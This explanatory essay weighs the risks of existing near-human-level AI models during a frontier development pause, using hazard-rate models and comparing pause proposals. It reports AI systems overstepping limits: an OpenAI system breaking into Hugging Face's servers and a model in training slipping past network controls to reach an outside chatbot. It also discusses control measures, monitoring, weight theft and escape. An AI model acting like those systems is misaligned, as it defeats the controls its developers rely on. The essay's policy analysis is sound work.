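# Risks from existing near-human-level AI models during a slowdown

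## What a slowdown stops and what it leaves running

A slowdown in frontier AI development is a deliberate reduction in how fast companies make their AI models more capable. A pause is a slowdown in which that development stops for a time. Most advocates want the extra time for safety research, meaning work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. In September 2026, for example, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026).

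A company that pauses training still has the files of its earlier models, and it usually keeps selling access to them and using them for its own work. Any danger from those models continues throughout the pause, so anyone who proposes a longer pause has to weigh that danger against what the extra months would achieve. The danger from weak models is small enough to ignore, but this is much less clear for models near human ability.

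### Models, weights and the uses of computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Nobody can recall them, because the copies are on other people's machines. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their frontier models secret and let customers send requests to the companies' servers.

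Training sets a model's weights. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that in this stage a model works through a dataset and acquires its basic capabilities. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running a finished model, called inference, is separate from training and normally leaves the weights unchanged.

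Much inference serves customers, but some is internal deployment, in which a company uses its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Staff may have a model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. The end point of delegating more and more of this work is the handoff, when humans let AI systems take over managing further AI development.

All these activities use the same limited supply of chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed in Gan's scenario, half goes to capabilities, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. A pause frees the half used for capabilities. One rule that Gan examines then gives all the company's computing power to customers, which more than doubles the amount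 of inference on existing models. Another moves the freed half to safety research, raising its share from 5 to 55 percent.

A near-human-level model here means one that can do much of the work of skilled professionals, including AI research, but does not yet surpass top experts in all areas. The leading models of late 2026 fall in that range. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that benchmark scores at Anthropic have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that outside evaluators at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, attribute most of the acceleration to AI.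 Human researchers still direct the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

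AI may pass through the near-human range quickly. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it takes 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Four risks and three kinds of pause

Models in this range pose four risks that do not depend on anyone building a stronger one:

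- **Theft:** an intruder or an insider copies the weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards.
- **Misuse:** a person uses a model for harm, for instance for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the two cases that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions.
- **Internal deployment with growing autonomy:** a company gives its own models longer tasks and wider permissions, until its staff no longer follow closely what the models do.
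- **Misaligned action:** a model does something that its developer or user did not intend and would have forbidden, as when an OpenAI system broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026, one of several such cases in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

How much a pause reduces these risks depends on what the company suspends, and people use "pause" to mean at least three different measures.

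The first measure, a halt on training new models, prevents the creation of stronger ones only if it covers every stage of the work. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January did not, because smaller-scale research continued inside the company, according to UA.News. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought his group's model put the figure slightly too low. Another Anthropic measure is a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model for AI research. Lifland expects that wait, if kept throughout the approach to superhuman AI, to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.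 These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a fairly short limit on internal deployment can slow development more than a longer delay to one training run.

A company can also finish a model and withhold it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. This is not a pause by the definition above, because the company can keep developing capabilities and can use the withheld model to do so. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased. A withheld model can still do harm. OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability.

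The third measure is to stop using the most capable models with tools. A tool is anything that lets a model do more than return text to a reader, such as a web browser, a program that executes code, or access to a company's files. In September 2026 OpenAI combined this measure with a halt to training. It suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The table treats each measure separately.

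| Risk | No new training | No public release | No tools for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief can still copy the weights of every finished model. | The withheld model is one more target, and probably the most valuable. | The weights stay where they were, and a thief can reconnect the tools. |
| Misuse | Customers keep their access to released models. | Outsiders cannot use the new model but keep the earlier ones. | Users can still get written help from the strongest models and can use weaker ones with tools. |
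| Internal deployment with growing autonomy | Staff can give existing models longer tasks and less supervision. | The company can put its new model to work at once. | Autonomy can still grow, but only among weaker models. |
| Misaligned action | Models in use can still act against instructions, though no longer during training. | The risk remains inside the company, where the strongest model runs. | Weaker models can still take forbidden actions; the strongest can still give deceptive answers. |

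None of the measures reduces the risk of theft. A company that wants to reduce it has to use the pause to improve security, which was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for the pretraining delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The table covers only the company that pauses. Open-weight models stay in circulation whatever that company does, and its competitors' models stay on the market.

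The exception for training in the first column is a gain. OpenAI's September suspension followed a training run in which a model that wasn't permitted to access the live internet found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This incident would not have happened if the company had not been training that model.

### State risk and step risk

The terms for this problem, "state risk" and "step risk", come from chapter 14 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). However, *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that some mentions of the distinction predate the book. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. For example, every additional month in a house with faulty wiring is another month in which a fire can start.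 A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. A patient who needs an operation faces the risk of the anaesthetic once, and an extra month on the waiting list does not in itself change that risk.

There is always some reason to end exposure to a state risk sooner. But the EA Forum entry points out that a step risk carries no presumption for or against delay, so the decision depends on the case. Whether to postpone an operation, for example, could depend on whether the surgeon will be better prepared next month.

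Gan applies the distinction to AI. State hazard comes from the presence of an AI model at a given level of capability, and it builds up with every month spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows, and in Gan's model it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause postpones step hazard while state hazard keeps building. In Gan's model, a pause therefore makes matters worse if nobody learns or builds anything useful during it, and the case for a pause depends entirely on what people do with the time.

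The assumption that speed doesn't affect step risk may be wrong. Amodei thinks the chance of losing control of a model isn't fixed but depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can examine its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer in a hurry may do worse on all three. If so, a slower pace lowers step risk directly, as well as through the research it leaves time for.

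According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low relative to the step risk from AI, and this was a large part of why he regarded fast progress in computer hardware as undesirable. But he was imagining a world without AI that could break into well-protected computer systems, and such AI would already exist during a pause in late 2026. The comparison therefore needs to be redone with the risks from existing models counted as part of the state risk.

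### Hazard rates in numbers

That comparison requires measuring both kinds of danger in the same unit, usually a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already. The background hazard, *w*, is the chance per month that existing models cause an irreversible catastrophe while development is paused. It is the same as state hazard, except that Gan counts only an irreversible loss of human control, while *w* also includes catastrophes that follow from theft or misuse.

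Suppose that *w* is 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. The figure is a little under 12 because each later month adds risk only if no catastrophe has already happened. The general formula for the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where the cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards. Here *H* is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 0.11. Over three years at the same rate, the probability is about 30 percent. At a tenth of the rate, 0.1 percent a month, it takes ten years to reach 11 percent.

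The 1 percent is the AI Futures Project's example of a legal cap on the existential risk that each company may impose per month. It is not an estimate of *w*, which nobody has measured. Because separate hazards add, three companies each exactly at that cap would together produce a cumulative hazard of 0.36 in a year, or a probability of about 30 percent.

On the same scale, the remaining hazard, *A*, is the total hazard still ahead once development resumes after a pause, if nothing more is learned first. A worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Gan adopts, puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. That figure is a judgement, and it corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Adding a year's pause beforehand, with *w* at 1 percent and no learning, raises the total to about 1.51, or a probability of 78 percent.

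A month of pause lowers the overall risk only if that month's safety research reduces the later hazard, *A*, by more than the month adds through *w*. The safety learning rate, *m*, is the fraction of *A* that one month of research removes. As Gan observes, nobody has measured this, so *m* is as uncertain as *w*.

Competition limits the time available for a slowdown. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match the developer's current capability. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the frontier in the leading country stood still.

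## How to weigh one more paused month

A developer that has paused can decide each month whether to wait for another. The decision depends on the background hazard *w*, the remaining hazard *A* and the safety learning rate *m*. Gan combines these into a rule that people can agree on even if they disagree about every number in it.

### What a month adds and what it removes

One more month of waiting adds *w* to the total hazard, and the month's research saves *m* × *A*. The net saving is

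*mA* − *w*

and the month lowers the probability of catastrophe if this is above zero. The same research is worth more when more danger lies ahead. If a month's work removes 5 percent of the later hazard, it saves 0.05 when *A* is 1 and only 0.005 when *A* is 0.1, while the exposure is the same in both cases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also weighs safety progress against the cost of waiting, and he likens the decision to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

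The rule needs Gan's simplifying assumption that, after the pause, the lab moves through the same capability levels, at the same pace and with the same share of computing power for safety, as it would have without the pause. Under this assumption, the pause changes only when the lab reaches each level and how much the researchers know by then.

For a pause of δ months, the calculation has three steps:

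1. In Gan's model, safety research protects existing models as well as future ones. The monthly danger therefore falls during the pause, from *w* at the start to *w*e^(−*mu*) after *u* months. Over the whole pause the exposure comes to *w*(1 − e^(−*m*δ))/*m*.
2. The hazard after the pause shrinks from *A* to *A*e^(−*m*δ), which saves *A*(1 − e^(−*m*δ)).
3. Subtracting the saving from the exposure gives the change in total hazard:

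Δ*H* = −[(1 − e^(−*m*δ))/*m*] × (*mA* − *w*)

This is Gan's Proposition 4. The part in square brackets is the length of the pause in what he calls effective months. It is smaller than δ because the researchers have already removed some of the danger by the later months, so those months count for less.

### Gan's worked example

Gan applies the formula to the takeoff period, the 18 months between the full automation of software engineering and AI that dominates top experts. The lab's computing power doubles every six months and its own models speed up its research, so capability rises slowly for about a year and then very fast. At full speed, the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those 3 months.

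At the start of this period Gan has *m* = 0.086, *A* = 1.386 and *w* = 0.00235. The 0.086 is a continuous rate, which removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard over a full month. At that rate, a month of pause removes 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, from the later hazard and adds 0.00235 during the pause, for a net reduction of about 0.117. This would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

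A twelve-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months. At 0.117 per effective month, it cuts the total hazard by about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and lowers the probability from 75 percent to 40 percent. The year of waiting contributes only 0.018 of the 0.511, and the rest is danger that remains after the pause.

Gan assumed the fall from 75 to 40 percent, though, and chose *m* so that a twelve-month pause would produce exactly that fall. Both probabilities come from *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project gives them "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. The 40 percent is also for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start, during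 which the lab's computing power stays constant and 5 percent of it goes to safety research. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same procedure would have given an *m* of about 0.037, less than half Gan's value.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1.386 | The AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe |
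| *m* | 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's 40 percent, which he treats as the outcome of a twelve-month pause |
| *w* | 0.00235 a month | Gan's assumptions about how the 1.386 divides among capability levels, and that half of it is state hazard |

Gan's low starting value for *w* deserves particular caution because it follows from his assumption that hazard rises steeply with capability, not from a study of how dangerous any existing model is. By month 15.9 of his scenario, *w* has reached about 8 percent a month, and a further month of pause at the usual level of safety research is no longer worthwhile. A pause in late 2026 would also probably begin before Gan's month zero, since the AI Futures Project's median estimates for full automation of software engineering run from 2027 to 2030. That might make the danger of losing control smaller than 0.00235, but his figure leaves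 out theft and misuse, which could make *w* larger.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) labels each input as a target, an assumption or a fitted value. Gan writes that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. The paper includes a milder case, with a 25 percent risk at full speed and a 10 percent risk on the regulated path. The proportional cut in hazard is the same as before, so this case provides no independent evidence about *m*.

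If someone accepts the 75 and 40 percent figures, the exact value of *w* hardly affects whether a pause should begin. The benefit of the first month is 0.119, so *w* would have to be about 12 percent a month, some fifty times Gan's figure, to cancel it. The disagreement is then mostly about *A* and *m*.

The learning rate also depends on how the company uses its computing power. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so moving all the freed research capacity to safety multiplies the computing power for safety by 11 but the learning rate by only 2.16. The first month is then worth 0.255, and a year's pause at the start leaves a 15 percent probability of catastrophe. If the company instead gives all its computing power to customers, learning continues at half its usual rate, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power.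 His formula gives a probability of catastrophe of about 57 percent after a year in that case.

### Why length never changes the sign in Gan's model

In Proposition 4, the number of effective months is positive for a pause of any length, so only the sign of *mA* − *w* determines whether the pause lowers or raises the risk. Each later month therefore changes the risk in the same direction as the first.

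This happens because research reduces the danger from existing and future models by the same proportion. After twelve months at Gan's learning rate, both *w* and *A* have fallen to about 36 percent of their starting values. The thirteenth month therefore adds 36 percent as much danger as the first did and removes 36 percent as much, so the net gain is smaller but still positive.

With Gan's inputs, a two-year pause would leave an 18 percent probability of catastrophe and a three-year pause about 8 percent. An endless pause would approach a total hazard of *w*/*m*, or 0.027, a probability of about 2.7 percent. Gan also shows that a lab with a limited lead minimizes risk either by not pausing or by using the whole lead, and that a pause of intermediate length is never strictly better. This remains true in his model if some of the knowledge loses its value as capability rises.

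This follows from the assumption of equal protection, which there are good reasons to doubt, so it is a poor argument for very long pauses in practice.

### When research does not protect existing models

A month of safety research during a pause probably gives some protection against the risks from existing models, but less than it gives against the risks from future ones. A thief who has copied a model's weights has no reason to install the developer's latest safeguards, and people who downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version. A better training method doesn't help with a finished model unless the developer retrains it. Some research does help with existing models, because a company can retrain a model that it runs on its own computers or improve its monitoring.

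The case of no protection is easy to calculate. The following is an original illustration with invented inputs, not a result from Gan's paper. Suppose that *w* stays constant throughout the pause, while research reduces the later hazard as before. The total hazard is then

*w*δ + *A*e^(−*m*δ)

Each further month costs *w*, and this cost no longer falls. The saving from a further month is *mA*e^(−*m*δ), which does fall, because less and less danger is left to remove. The pause should end when the two are equal, which gives a best length of

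δ\* = ln(*mA*/*w*)/*m*

If *w* is at least as large as *mA* from the beginning, the best length is zero.

Take *m* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.5, so that the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 39.3 percent. The best length then depends heavily on *w*:

| Background hazard *w* | Best length of pause | Probability of catastrophe at that length | Length at which the pause becomes worse than none |
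|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a month | 64 months | 8.1 percent | About 500 months |
| 1 percent a month | 18 months | 31.8 percent | About 45 months |
| 2 percent a month | 4.5 months | 38.7 percent | About 9 months |
| 2.5 percent a month | No pause | 39.3 percent | Immediately |

Raising *w* from 1 to 2 percent a month shortens the best pause by about three quarters. It also removes most of the reason to pause, because the best pause then lowers the probability by less than one percentage point instead of 7.5.

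Misjudging *w* therefore raises the probability of catastrophe. If a government believes that *w* is 1 percent and pauses for 18 months, but the true figure is 2 percent, the probability rises to about 43 percent. If it makes the opposite mistake and pauses for only 4.5 months when *w* is 1 percent, the probability is about 36 percent, which is worse than the 32 percent it could have had but still better than not pausing.

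Faster research can justify either a longer or a shorter pause. With *A* at 0.5 and *w* at 1 percent, the best length rises from 13.5 months when *m* is 0.03 to about 18 months when *m* is 0.05. It falls to 11.5 months when *m* is 0.2, because research that fast removes most of the later danger early and leaves little reason to wait.

The constant-*w* formula barely changes Gan's twelve-month example, giving 40.6 percent instead of 40, because his *w* is so small. But extending the pause now helps only up to about 46 months, after which it makes things worse. Both 46 months and the table's 18 months are longer than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up. With *w* at or below 1 percent and these other inputs, competition would end the pause before the background hazard made extending it harmful.

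### Low remaining hazard, and research that achieves nothing

Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, and the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. These estimates do not cover the same period or event as the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, but they show that *A* could be much smaller.

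A total risk of 5 percent corresponds to an *A* of 0.051. If *m* is 0.05, the first month of a pause saves only 0.0026, so no pause helps unless *w* is below 0.26 percent a month. If *w* is a constant 1 percent a month, a year's pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 5 percent to almost 14 percent.

This comparison keeps *w* fixed while *A* falls. When Gan reruns his scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, he instead scales all the hazards together, so *w* shrinks along with *A* and the case for a pause looks much the same at every level. His approach makes sense if the dangers from present and future models have the same cause, such as misalignment. In that case, someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely should lower both numbers.

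But the risk that a criminal uses a stolen model to make a biological weapon would remain even if future models turned out to be easy to align. Someone who expects later models to be safe and to help with defence, but worries that current ones will be stolen or used by terrorists, could reasonably have a small *A* and a relatively large *w*. That person should want a short pause or none. Two people who both put the total risk of further development at 5 percent can therefore disagree about pausing, and more evidence about future models may not settle their disagreement.

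A pause also has no value if safety research achieves nothing, because when *m* is zero, the formula leaves only the exposure, *w*δ. With Gan's *w*, a twelve-month pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard and raises the probability from 75 percent to 75.7 percent. The increase is small only because he assumes a small *w*.

Gan finds an exception when he drops the assumption that the lab resumes at its old pace. Here, computing power keeps growing during the pause and quadruples in a year, so the lab then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything. Waiting adds 0.028 to the hazard, and the shorter time at later levels subtracts 0.201.

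A slowdown without useful research has the opposite effect. Gan considers a rule that limits capabilities research to 7.7 percent of the lab's computing power, which stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. The lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. The results differ because the lab spends the extra time from a pause at the bottom of the capability range, where Gan assumes there is little danger.

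However, catching up quickly after the pause could add more risk than it avoids if haste makes each step of progress more dangerous. Similarly, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power countries hold back under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

Research that is useful for today's models may also be less useful for later ones. Gan tests this by assuming that half of the knowledge loses its value during takeoff. A year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60. The pause is still worthwhile with his inputs.

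The calculation leaves out some losses and dangers. Gan's main scenario counts no hazard after AI dominates top experts, because he assumes that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. If the danger continues past that point, *A* is larger. The formula also omits what people lose by waiting for better AI services, which he measures separately and does not convert into risk. And he assumes that the lab follows the rules of the pause, so *w* and *m* do not include cheating or evasion.

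### Why incident counts cannot replace the background hazard

The incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, do not measure *w*, because *w* covers irreversible catastrophes and those incidents were far smaller. After its incidents, OpenAI could still suspend training and take tools away from its most capable models.

The AI Futures Project prefers to set the threshold for an irreversible takeover early, such as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or when the US government can no longer shut down frontier AI companies. A late threshold, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments have lost the power to intervene. The project admits that the early thresholds are still somewhat vague, but a company that can switch off its models has not crossed them.

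Using the number of incidents as *w* gives absurd results. If there were four serious incidents in a year and each counted as an irreversible catastrophe, the cumulative hazard would be 4, and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 98 percent.

A better calculation multiplies the rate of incidents by the chance that an incident becomes an irreversible catastrophe. At four incidents a year, *w* is about 1.1 percent a month if that chance is 1 in 30, and about 0.011 percent a month if it is 1 in 3,000. With the earlier inputs of *m* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.5, and a constant *w*, the best pause is about 16 months in the first case and nine years in the second. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, because no incident so far has become such a catastrophe.

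Even this calculation could miss some of the danger. A thief might copy a model without anyone noticing, and the first visible event could be a catastrophe. The incident count also depends on how carefully people look, so a company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents even if its models have not become more dangerous.

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't narrow *w* down much either. The chance of a year without one is 99.9 percent if *w* is 0.01 percent a month, 89 percent if it is 1 percent, and about 3 percent if it is 25 percent. A quiet year is therefore evidence against extremely high values, but it doesn't help us choose between values that would support a pause of several months and values that would support one of several years.

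Incidents are still evidence. If a model escapes a restriction that its developer considered reliable, for example, it makes sense to raise one's estimate of *w*, though how much to raise it is a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report on frontier companies contains no quantitative risk estimates, even though many of the companies shared internal information for it.

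## The case for a long pause

People who want development to stop for years can accept that existing models are dangerous. They argue that the next models would be far more dangerous, which makes *A* large and *w* small, and that researchers need a long time to reduce that danger.

The dangers differ in whether humanity could recover from them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) list harms that people could do with increasingly capable AI tools, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance. They think humanity could probably survive all of these. The harm they consider irreversible comes from an AI that no longer acts as a tool and can permanently take power from humans. Since *w* counts only irreversible catastrophes, someone who agrees with them can expect terrible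 events during a pause and still put *w* close to zero.

Three proposals are based on this reasoning. They differ in how long they would hold back development and how capable models could become first.

### Plan A: stop at the level of top experts

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario that runs year by year to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the US government makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave as the authors think they really would.

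The two governments make a deal in the late 2020s. They trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. New training stops for some months. From the early 2030s, companies again train stronger models, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander describes a plan to spend roughly ten years at that level, but the scenario's dates leave only about five. The handoff comes around 2040, and an intelligence explosion follows soon after.

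The long hold in Plan A therefore applies to models that do not exist yet and would be more dangerous than those of 2026. Plan A accepts a higher *w* on the expectation that such models will speed up safety research, which raises *m*.

They also want people to use the models very widely. Companies would run millions to billions of copies, which would take over most white-collar work, help cure diseases and produce economic growth of more than 100 percent in some years. Anyone in the world could have access, and billions of copies would do alignment research.

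The rules depend on the work. A company can run a model for ordinary business and personal use without logging what the model does, provided the model is behind the frontier and still has filters against misuse. Operators must log riskier work, such as research related to engineered pandemics or the construction of robots and chips. Models that do AI research run only inside special research data centres, under the strictest controls. The governments also confine AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones, where inspectors can check that nobody turns a medical technology into a weapon.

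Plan A makes almost everything about AI research public except the weights. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calls for companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Guards search for storage devices on people entering and leaving the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, according to Alexander.

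That last claim depends on the size of the models. Plan A limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, or one terabyte, would take about 12 days. A model would have to be about 630 terabytes for copying to take twenty years. For smaller models, protection would come mainly from someone noticing the theft, which is easier because Plan A also makes the outgoing data public.

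Alexander writes that safety during the hold depends mainly on control, meaning measures that prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Models from other companies and countries monitor each model's actions and report anything suspicious to humans. People read the models' written reasoning. Researchers deliberately create misaligned models, under tight security, to test whether models of that ability could escape. Alexander thinks none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, which is why the governments in the scenario stop below that level.

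The scenario does not claim that this would be safe. It tentatively concludes that Plan A would probably prevent a loss of control if governments carried it out well. That judgement covers the whole plan, including the return to faster development, so it can't be used as a value for *w*.

Some of the risk would come from models changing after release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Plan A's safety checks rely on studying a model before deployment, so they could become worthless if the model later picks up new abilities. According to the critique, the scenario includes no procedure for the governments to settle a dispute over whether to ban such a model. Without one, *w* could rise during the hold even if nobody trained a new model.

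### A halt that could last decades

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Their pause would start earlier than Plan A's, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and would last longer, possibly decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

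Some advocates of a long pause want governments to lift it only when the danger has passed. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over several years and broad agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to take development further.

The halt would limit the number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft treaty in the full version of *An International Agreement* (2025) bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier of its time, took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Within 120 days, governments must move every cluster of chips more powerful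 than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) into declared facilities.

Models that already exist receive much milder treatment:

- Companies may keep offering them to customers, as long as inspectors can verify that the chips are not doing prohibited work. If the inspectors cannot verify this, the operators must turn the chips off.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This is to prevent people from turning old models into much stronger ones.
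- People may go on using open-weight models. The drafters counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and they consider it impossible to stop people from using those whose developers have published the weights.

These terms leave room for misuse. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could spend a week retraining an open-weight model for a harmful purpose without breaking any rule. A ten-week run would reach the 10^23 limit. The group would have to report a run that long, but if it didn't, inspectors might not find out.

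Scher and colleagues did not consider this a serious gap because, in their view, the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They insist on stopping before dangerous models exist because it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. They say governments must control a model's use, as well as further training, if running it could cause a catastrophe or if it can automate a large part of AI research.

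By late 2026 that condition was much closer to being met, as the abilities of OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's unreleased models show. A halt that began now would probably need the intrusive controls on use that the draft was meant to avoid. The draft was written for a world with a lower *w*, and its mild treatment of existing models becomes harder to defend with each month that its adoption is delayed.

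### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for much less, "an extra year or two". He proposed slowing progress rather than halting it, so models would still improve during that time and *w* would probably rise with them.

His argument can hold with a smaller *A* and without a scientific breakthrough. He thinks more careful development lowers the risk of losing control, so an extra year would help if companies used it to apply methods they already have. MIRI's researchers doubt that present methods could be enough, however carefully companies apply them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with such methods.

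Even Amodei's request would probably require cooperation between rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal with China might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

### Small monthly risks add up

The best objection is that a low monthly risk becomes a high one over several years. If the monthly risk *w* is 0.1 percent, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is about 6 percent over five years and 21 percent over twenty. If *w* is 0.5 percent, the five-year chance is 26 percent. The objection applies especially to Plan A, in which billions of copies of expert-level models would work throughout the economy.

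Alexander answers that control would keep *w* low, because companies that no longer have to race can watch their models closely and avoid designs whose reasoning humans cannot read. This is plausible, since a company under less pressure has fewer reasons to skip precautions. But nobody has tried to contain billions of expert-level models for five years, and the plan depends on American and Chinese inspectors doing their jobs well throughout.

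Alexander also accepts that a pause can last too long. Arms-control agreements break down, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might succeed after a little more than a decade, and better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe superintelligence might help prevent. He concludes that governments should plan to finish within a decade or two. This answers part of the objection, but most of these dangers are separate from *w* and would have to be added to it.

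MIRI's researchers would reduce the exposure by keeping models weaker. They acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Keeping models weaker would also mean learning less, because it gives up the extra research labour that Plan A depends on. MIRI's researchers accept this because they do not expect early human-level AI to solve alignment reliably. In the formula, they accept a lower *m* in order to lower *w*.

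Another reply, from a reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, is to ban all new models but let companies keep running the widely deployed ones. The reader argues that these probably won't cause a loss of human control, however people combine them. Experience with a model does provide some reassurance about that danger, but it provides much less about terrorism or theft, and none about the expert-level models that Plan A would create in the 2030s. One of the scenario's authors replied that a full stop was a serious option and might be better than Plan A.

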